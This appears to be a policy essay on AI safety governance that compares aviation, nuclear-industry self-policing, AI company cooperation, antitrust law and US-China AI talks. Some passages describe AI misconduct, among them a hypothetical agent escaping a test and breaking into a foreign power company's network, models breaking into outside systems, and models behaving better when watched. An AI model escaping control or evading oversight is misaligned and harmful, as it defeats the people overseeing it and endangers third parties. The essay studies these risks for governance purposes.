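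Russian airlines kept flying at home and to countries that would accept them. Exclusion from much of the world's aviation market was expensive, but it did not make Russia change its policy on the aircraft or the war. It may also have made Russian flights less safe, because airlines struggled to get genuine parts. Russia made this argument when it asked ICAO's members for relief from sanctions in 2025.

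Neither side has left the organisation. In June 2025 the council asked Russia to report within 30 days on what it had done about interference with satellite navigation around the Baltic (ICAO (2025)). The council could not enforce the request, but it was already in place to make it and to warn other members about the danger.

### Would it work for AI?

An airliner crash is hard to hide, and investigators can usually find out what caused it. An AI model might help a criminal write malicious software without the model's developer or the victim knowing. Even when the harm is obvious, people may disagree about whether the model made much difference.

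The airline and the manufacturer also bear much of the cost of a crash. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Malaysia Airlines, which was already losing money, lost so many customers after its two disasters in 2014 that the government took full control. A crash can put people off flying with other airlines too, which gives competitors a reason to help each other prevent crashes. AI companies have some of these incentives, since customers dislike unreliable products and a scandal could bring new laws for the whole industry. But a disease engineered with an AI's help would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the company responsible, and the company could not pay for the damage.

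People made aviation safe by learning from accidents that killed thousands. That method fails if humanity cannot recover from the first serious accident with an AI system. Studying the smaller failures that come first could still help, if they resemble the serious one closely enough to serve as warnings.

The market pressures that support aviation safety would be difficult to reproduce for AI. Officials can refuse to let an aircraft land. Governments could similarly make safety tests a condition for selling AI services to their citizens, but anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. The United States and China could also do without each other's customers because their home markets are large enough, much as Russia has kept its airlines flying.

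AI standards would also need to change faster than aviation standards. An AI company may release several new models in the time ICAO takes to adopt a typical standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

Incident reporting needs much less agreement. Staff can describe a near miss to an organisation that removes their names even if companies have not agreed on how to test a model, or governments on who may sell one. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators. Each country could do this alone. Reports could later feed peer review among companies or an incident channel between governments, but they would be useful without either.

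People would still need a reason to report incidents. NASA's promise of protection is valuable to pilots because they have licences to lose. Most AI researchers don't, and their employers may fear bad publicity more than a fine. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues that organisations have little motivation to share incidents with outsiders unless the law requires or rewards it. A government could require companies to report serious incidents and protect employees who report other incidents in confidence.

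A warning about a confusing runway helps every pilot and endangers nobody, but a detailed account of how an AI model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape. The organisation receiving the reports would have to keep some details secret until developers had fixed the fault, as software companies do with security flaws. The secrecy would delay the lessons, and some faults in AI models have no complete fix.

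The practice of filing differences would be just as easy to copy. If governments or companies agreed on a safety standard, each could publish the parts it did not follow and explain why. None would have to admit an inspector, and a rival that refused one rule could still follow the others. Some would file false statements, as some governments do in aviation. But a company that had publicly promised to run a test would find it harder to drop the test quietly, and employees who knew the promise was false would have a specific false statement to report.

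## Safety cooperation between competing companies

Airlines share data on their mistakes while competing for passengers, but many people doubt that AI companies will do the same. They argue that a company that shares its safety work may help a rival catch up, that investors may punish a company that delays a product, and that competition law may forbid companies to agree on a delay. On this view, each company will delay a product only if its rivals do too. The American nuclear power industry is a good test of this argument, because its companies have inspected and graded one another's plants since a serious accident in 1979.

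### What reactor operators did after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion, and the owner came close to bankruptcy.

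Eighteen months earlier a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so it survived. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wanted to warn their other owners, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

By the end of 1979 the power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, spend about two weeks at each plant. They watch people work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice instead of the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and keeps the report confidential so staff can speak freely.

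The grades matter because chief executives see them. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives had to attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, where the heads of poorly run plants had to answer for the plants' performance. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew how his two reactors in Michigan were doing but was less sure about two coal-fired units in Ohio. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a plant's grade also affects what it pays the industry's collective insurance company. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some owners to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed particular faults.

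INPO did not have this authority from the start. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think-tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it.

### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study based on well over a hundred interviews, explains why competitors' engineers could walk through one another's plants. After Three Mile Island, the owners believed that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against all of them. They also had a financial stake in one another's safety, because since 1975 the law has required the owner of every large American reactor to help pay the victims of a serious accident at any other. An owner's maximum liability for one accident is now more than $150 million per reactor.

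The owners also had little to lose by sharing, because in 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies. A company that told another how to avoid a fault lost no customers. INPO survived the 1990s, when several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which suggests that an established system can withstand some rivalry. It is less clear whether competitors would have created one.

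INPO also relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner had done little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the two top executives soon left. In Rees's account, INPO drew much of its power from the threat of NRC action. William Reilly, who co-chaired the official inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO a complement to government and "not a substitute" for it.

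### How much safer the plants became

In 1980 American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. Since the early 2000s the figure has been about 90%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one, and no American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules, experienced operators bought plants from weaker ones, and some of the worst plants closed. INPO's Jeff Place gives the power companies' teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant can run for months with an undetected dangerous fault.

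In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only about a centimetre of metal lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO, the industry's own safety body, nor the NRC, the federal regulator, had found the hole, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

Self-policing also did less where safety was expensive. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by an American watchdog group, listed 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least one plant. After Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters that trap radioactivity when operators have to release gas from a damaged reactor. American companies thought the filters too costly, according to Physics Today. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, NRC staff recommended them, at $15 million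 to $20 million per reactor, but the commission did not require them. Better training and maintenance, by contrast, partly paid for themselves by keeping plants running.

Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, makes the opposite complaint. He thinks INPO has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork because nobody in it has to weigh the cost of safety against the benefit of cheap electricity. Sceptics of AI regulation would probably say the same about an AI equivalent.

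### Across the Cold War divide

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 showed Western companies that a Soviet accident could turn voters in their own countries against nuclear power. In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, the world's reactor operators met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which opened regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Operators of Soviet-built and Western reactors visited each other's plants, and teams from several countries later began to inspect plants much as INPO does.

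Rivals could accept these visits because they were to civilian power stations and the members were operators, not governments. But WANO was weaker than INPO because it had no regulator behind it and, for years, its inspections were voluntary. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member. After that disaster, WANO inspected plants more often and paid more attention to their design and emergency plans, so it, like the American system, became stronger only after an accident.

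### What AI companies share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from misuse and worrying new capabilities. The forum has nothing like INPO's inspections or grades. According to Analytics Insight, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also began cooperating in April 2026 against companies that copy their models by collecting the models' answers. Copying hurts the sales of all three, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would cooperate on safety when doing so would reduce sales.

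In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The tests covered "misalignment" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), among other things, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025). Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with harmful requests. In one of OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, while OpenAI's answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company published results that partly embarrassed it. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of use, but kept access open for safety tests.

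The exercise covered only models that were already on sale, so the tests came too late to affect the decision to release them. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have feared legal trouble if they tested unreleased models. They may equally have wanted to protect their secrets.

Outside assessors can see more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI remove confidential details and ask for delays. METR therefore works inside two rivals at once, which makes it the closest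 thing in AI to an INPO team. Unlike INPO, METR publishes its findings, but neither company has to follow its recommendations.

The companies can also coordinate on urgent problems. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the American government and are withholding their methods while users switch to newer standards. This meant giving up some scientific credit, but it did not put them at a disadvantage in competing to build better models. They also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

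### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have independent directors oversee all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

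The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they accepted:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
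| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a first compliance review by independent directors |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Directors are involved, as in the INPO system, where a bad report could reach the board. But INPO judges every plant by the same criteria and shows each chief executive how the others are doing. If six auditors used six different methods, no one could compare the companies. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

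### "We will if they will"

AI companies openly make their restraint conditional. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated pause and said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualify. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months, and no laboratory did.

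Critics doubt that the offers are sincere. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher quoted in Outlook Business, thinks that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause to attract investors and has no plan to carry it out. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

Investors have not punished AI companies for talking about danger. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. No leading company has yet held back its best model long enough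 to show how investors would react.

### What competition law allows

American law forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning whatever the justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains. His two articles suggest roughly this ranking:

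| Form of cooperation | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| One company pauses by itself | Low, because it has agreed nothing with anyone |
| Companies share information on cyberattacks | Low where a 2015 cybersecurity law exempts it |
| Companies test each other's models | Moderate, and less certain for unreleased models |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests can trigger a pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
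| Companies formally agree to pause | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |

Felstead notes that a pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties to hold, and that these are also the best evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement. A safety motive may not protect the companies legally. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

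The White House accord gives companies an official reason to meet, but it does not exempt them from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that an agreement among oil companies to prop up prices was illegal even if federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

AI companies that discuss safety with each other already face legal risk. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). On 18 September, a lawsuit accused those three companies and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow development (Hetzscholdt, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, 2026). A company that loses a case like this may have to pay three times the damage.

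AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the AI task force, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would also protect the leading companies from competition.

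Most safety work does not need such an exemption. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would protect only the sharing of information on threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are also rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old guidelines, which included "safety zones" for low-risk projects, in December 2024.

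INPO's history suggests a way to restrain companies without a joint pause. When INPO persuaded an owner to shut a plant, it reduced the supply of electricity, but only from that plant and only until the owner fixed a particular fault. An assessor could urge one company to hold back one model for a similar reason, without asking its rivals to stop. This should be easier to defend in court than a joint pause, though it would not slow the race as a whole. Only a law could do that without the risk of a conspiracy claim, because companies that obey a legal order to stop are not conspiring.

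### Do AI companies share a common fate?

Suppose a company finds a safety fix that would cut a rival's chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident at the rival would cost the company $30 billion, through new regulation and frightened customers, but would also bring it $10 billion of the rival's business. Sharing the fix is worth 1% of the $20 billion difference, or $200 million, to the company. The company would gain from sharing if making the rival more competitive cost it less than that. If the accident would instead bring it $30 billion of the rival's business, the company would have no selfish reason to share.

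Deciding to cooperate on safety was easy for reactor owners in 1979, because they could not win one another's customers and had no lead to lose. Cooperation is riskier for AI companies, because their customers can switch to a competitor within minutes and a safety technique they share may also make the rival's model more useful.

AI companies share some of the danger from one another's safety failures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some technology and government leaders renewed calls for curbs on AI as a whole after AI models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. The companies could share more of the risk by paying into a common fund for victims, as owners of nuclear reactors must. That would give each company a direct financial reason to care about the others' safety, although no fund could cover the worst disasters they warn about.

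The common fate also binds AI companies less completely than it bound reactor owners. Every American reactor owner has remained a member of INPO, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and nobody can run a power reactor without a licence. An AI developer can stay out of the Frontier Model Forum and the accord. American companies that accepted burdensome restraints would have to worry about Chinese competitors, whom American regulators cannot shut down.

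### Is the threat of regulation credible?

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day the companies signed it, the vice-president praised working with them instead of regulating them. The accord leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". But a company that missed the December deadline would face no stated penalty.

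The government has nevertheless shown that it can take a model out of use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The possibility of a forced withdrawal is a more immediate threat than most industries face from their regulators.

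It does little to support self-policing, however, because companies cannot tell how to avoid it. The NRC publishes its rules and keeps inspectors at every plant, so an owner that followed INPO's advice could expect less trouble from the government. The framework for reviewing AI models is secret. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged Trump to publish it. Until the government does so, a company that passes a tough audit cannot be sure that the result will count in its favour, and one that hires a lenient auditor may fare just as well.

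## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

American companies cannot restrain their Chinese competitors, so an agreement that covers both has to come from the two governments. They have discussed AI since 2023 while competing to lead in it. By December 2026 they had agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that officials should meet to discuss AI's risks, and that each side should be able to warn the other of serious AI incidents. They had not agreed to limit their AI development or to let anyone inspect it.

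### The first promises, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together, but accepted no specific obligations. The next day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies on plans to test new models before release.

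Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI. Their officials held only one round before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Each country did co-sponsor the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly that year, but neither was binding.

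The most specific promise came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan recalls. The statement may have changed nothing, because the United States had made the same promise on its own in 2022 and neither country is known to have planned to let software launch a nuclear weapon. It also doesn't cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response, which could shape a president's decision in the few minutes available. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), considers the statement important but sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

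### Paris and the two national plans

In February 2025 about 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement at a summit in Paris calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The new Trump administration refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement contained too little about national security. The statement contained almost nothing about catastrophic risks, so the American refusal is better evidence that the administration disliked international rules than that it was unwilling to deal with China over a particular danger.

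The two governments published national plans three days apart in July 2025. The American plan was to build data centres faster, export American AI to allies, enforce chip controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China's plan called for cooperation through the United Nations, open-source technology, common safety standards and shared information on threats. Both governments wanted better tests for dangerous models, but the United States assigned this work mainly to its own agencies, while China wanted it done by international bodies in which China would have considerable influence.

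China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, it began work in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share in AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg takes as a criticism of American chip controls. The organisation could help poorer countries and spread Chinese models and standards, but it has no authority over the American companies that build the strongest systems.

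### What each side said it agreed to in September 2026

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The discussion took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Economic officials led both sides, although the incidents that worry them most would probably involve armed forces or intelligence agencies.

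President Trump took a different position in public, telling the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The next night the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

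The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's fact sheet. The Chinese version comes from the account of the talks by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), and Xinhua's list of results, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Trump's own views in the table come from his post and the Chinese version of his remarks, both of which appear in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

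| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November | The same purpose, with the next round in November |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Preventing misuse | Not in the passage on AI | Xi said the two countries could do this jointly |
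| Human control of AI | Not in the passage on AI | Xi said it was essential |
| Trump's view | He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" | He said the two countries should "strengthen cooperation on AI" |

The accounts agree on the dialogue and the channel. Three days after the talks, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two presidents had agreed to prevent misuse jointly, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). In the ministry's account of the talks, Xi had only suggested this. The Americans had likewise said that both sides would use the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese documents avoid. One government's description of a shared promise is therefore weak evidence that the other made it.

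Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to trigger the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

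### The Shenzhen meeting and the chip rules

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed instead to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

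The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua reported nothing about military decisions or model testing, and no remark by Trump on AI. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement.

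Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The first version might require a person to approve every target, while the second could let a general approve an operation once and leave software to choose targets for a week. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In February 2026, both countries had declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

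Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The rule requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which had used such centres to get around import limits. It took effect on the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. If Moonshot is right, the rule will affect the AI race far more than anything the two presidents agreed.

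Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts expect the chip curbs to test the improvement in relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

Chip controls can coexist with sincere talks. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, including the years when Washington and Moscow signed their main nuclear treaties. But Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among the things Xi most wanted from the September visit. As long as Washington refuses to offer them, it has little to give China in return for commitments that would require sacrifices.

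### Why this is not arms control

Lonergan treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they do not restrain either country's work on AI, do not change the balance of power between them, and have no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks both governments have reason to want fewer misunderstandings. China warned in a 2021 paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, though it also worries that AI could threaten Communist Party rule, a concern the United States does not share.

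The two countries have promised only to talk, so the usual objections to an AI treaty barely apply to their agreement. For the same reason, the agreement is poor evidence that they could accept limits.

A commitment to human control of military decisions is different because, if the two countries meant it seriously, it would restrict what their armed forces may do. It would also be very hard to verify, because a foreign inspector who saw an officer press a button would not know whether the officer had considered the decision or simply accepted the software's recommendation.

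### The hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up a direct line in June 1963. The line, popularly called the "red telephone", was a pair of teleprinter links, and operators at each end exchanged test messages every hour.

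The hotline's first serious use was in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American planes were going to its aid. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was joining the war. But two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved warships closer to Syria.

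The hotline also did not stop leaders from lying. When President Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. In 2013, Washington and Moscow added links for cyber incidents, which are probably the closest precedent for an AI channel. The Obama administration used one in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, but the interference was deliberate, not a misunderstanding that a message could clear up.

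The agreement on incidents at sea, signed in May 1972, addressed a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes colliding, and pilots had been flying mock attacks on the other side's ships. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not aim guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. It did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, usually without publicity.

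American officials later said that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, roughly 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the annual meetings continued through most of the hostility of the early 1980s. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail there.

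The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon it believed was spying, Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the military hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials will not speak to the Americans until China's top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. In 2014 the two countries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It reported far fewer after Biden and Xi met that November, which suggests that China's leaders could have reduced them earlier.

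AI incidents would be harder to handle than a near-collision. Both captains can see how close their ships are, but a government may not know that a model built in its country has broken into a foreign network. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the computers of a Chinese power company. Washington could use the channel to explain that this was an accident and help China shut the agent out. But the company would first have to notice and report the escape, and Beijing would have to believe an explanation it could not check. If China's defensive AI had already retaliated, the message might come too late.

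It would help if the governments required companies to report escapes within hours, named officials who can answer at any time without waiting for the country's leaders, and agreed on what a first message should contain. In that message, a government could say simply that an operation was unauthorised or that it was still investigating. The annual naval meetings are also worth copying because they let specialists discuss small incidents before a large one occurs.

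### Which subjects help a rival least?

Talks between specialists could also help a rival improve its AI, so the choice of subject matters. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on technical AI safety work. The work might advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They find that verification methods and common protocols are among the more suitable subjects.

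The risk of discussing AI tests, as Bessent wants to do, depends on what the two governments share. They could compare how long they test a model before release, who tests it, and how they keep it from behaving better because it is being watched. This would do little to improve a rival's models. Exchanging the questions used to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons would be much riskier, because good questions may reveal what a country's weapons experts know. Exact scores could also show which of a country's models would be most useful to an attacker.

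Shih and colleagues would start with narrow, checkable claims. The American and Chinese governments have both endorsed versions of "AI always remains under human control", but that is not this kind of claim.

Experts from the two countries have suggested more precise wording. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants to ban AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Both took part in the unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run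 since 2019. AsiaOne reported in September that neither government had publicly endorsed their proposals.

These limits would reveal almost nothing about either country's AI, and each country would be safer if the other followed them. But they are promises about what armed forces will do in a crisis, and neither side could check them in advance. Work on testing and monitoring is less dramatic, but each side could at least see whether the other's specialists attended and contributed anything useful.

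### Two readings of the talks

To a sceptic, the talks let both governments look responsible without giving anything up. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent presents the American lead as a safety measure. China can use the talks to press for chips and to appear more reasonable than the United States, while it builds its own organisation with other countries. Each side could also learn from incident warnings where the other's systems are weak. The Geneva talks of 2024 led to no second round, and the older military hotline failed when the Americans most wanted to use it. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to exploit any agreement, and they could fairly say that nothing since 2023 has tested their prediction, because China has not promised to stop doing anything it wanted to do.

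On a hopeful reading, officials learn to work together through small agreements like the incident channel, which prepares them for larger ones. An administration that had refused to sign the Paris statement and that publicly rejects international control of AI still proposed the channel to its main rival. The two countries agreed to it while competing openly, and kept talking when the chip rules became stricter. In 1963 the hotline came less than seven weeks before the partial test ban, and in 1972 the agreement on incidents at sea came one day before the first limits on long-range missiles.

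The timing is only limited evidence that the hotline and the naval agreement led to arms control. The Cuban missile crisis probably helped produce both the hotline and the test ban, and the naval agreement and the missile limits were parts of the same summit. Washington and Beijing have had hotlines for decades without agreeing to arms control. The sceptics describe the results of the AI talks so far more accurately, since no one can point to a model, weapon or training run that either country has given up because of them. The talks may still be useful, because the naval agreement probably prevented some dangerous accidents even though it limited no weapons.

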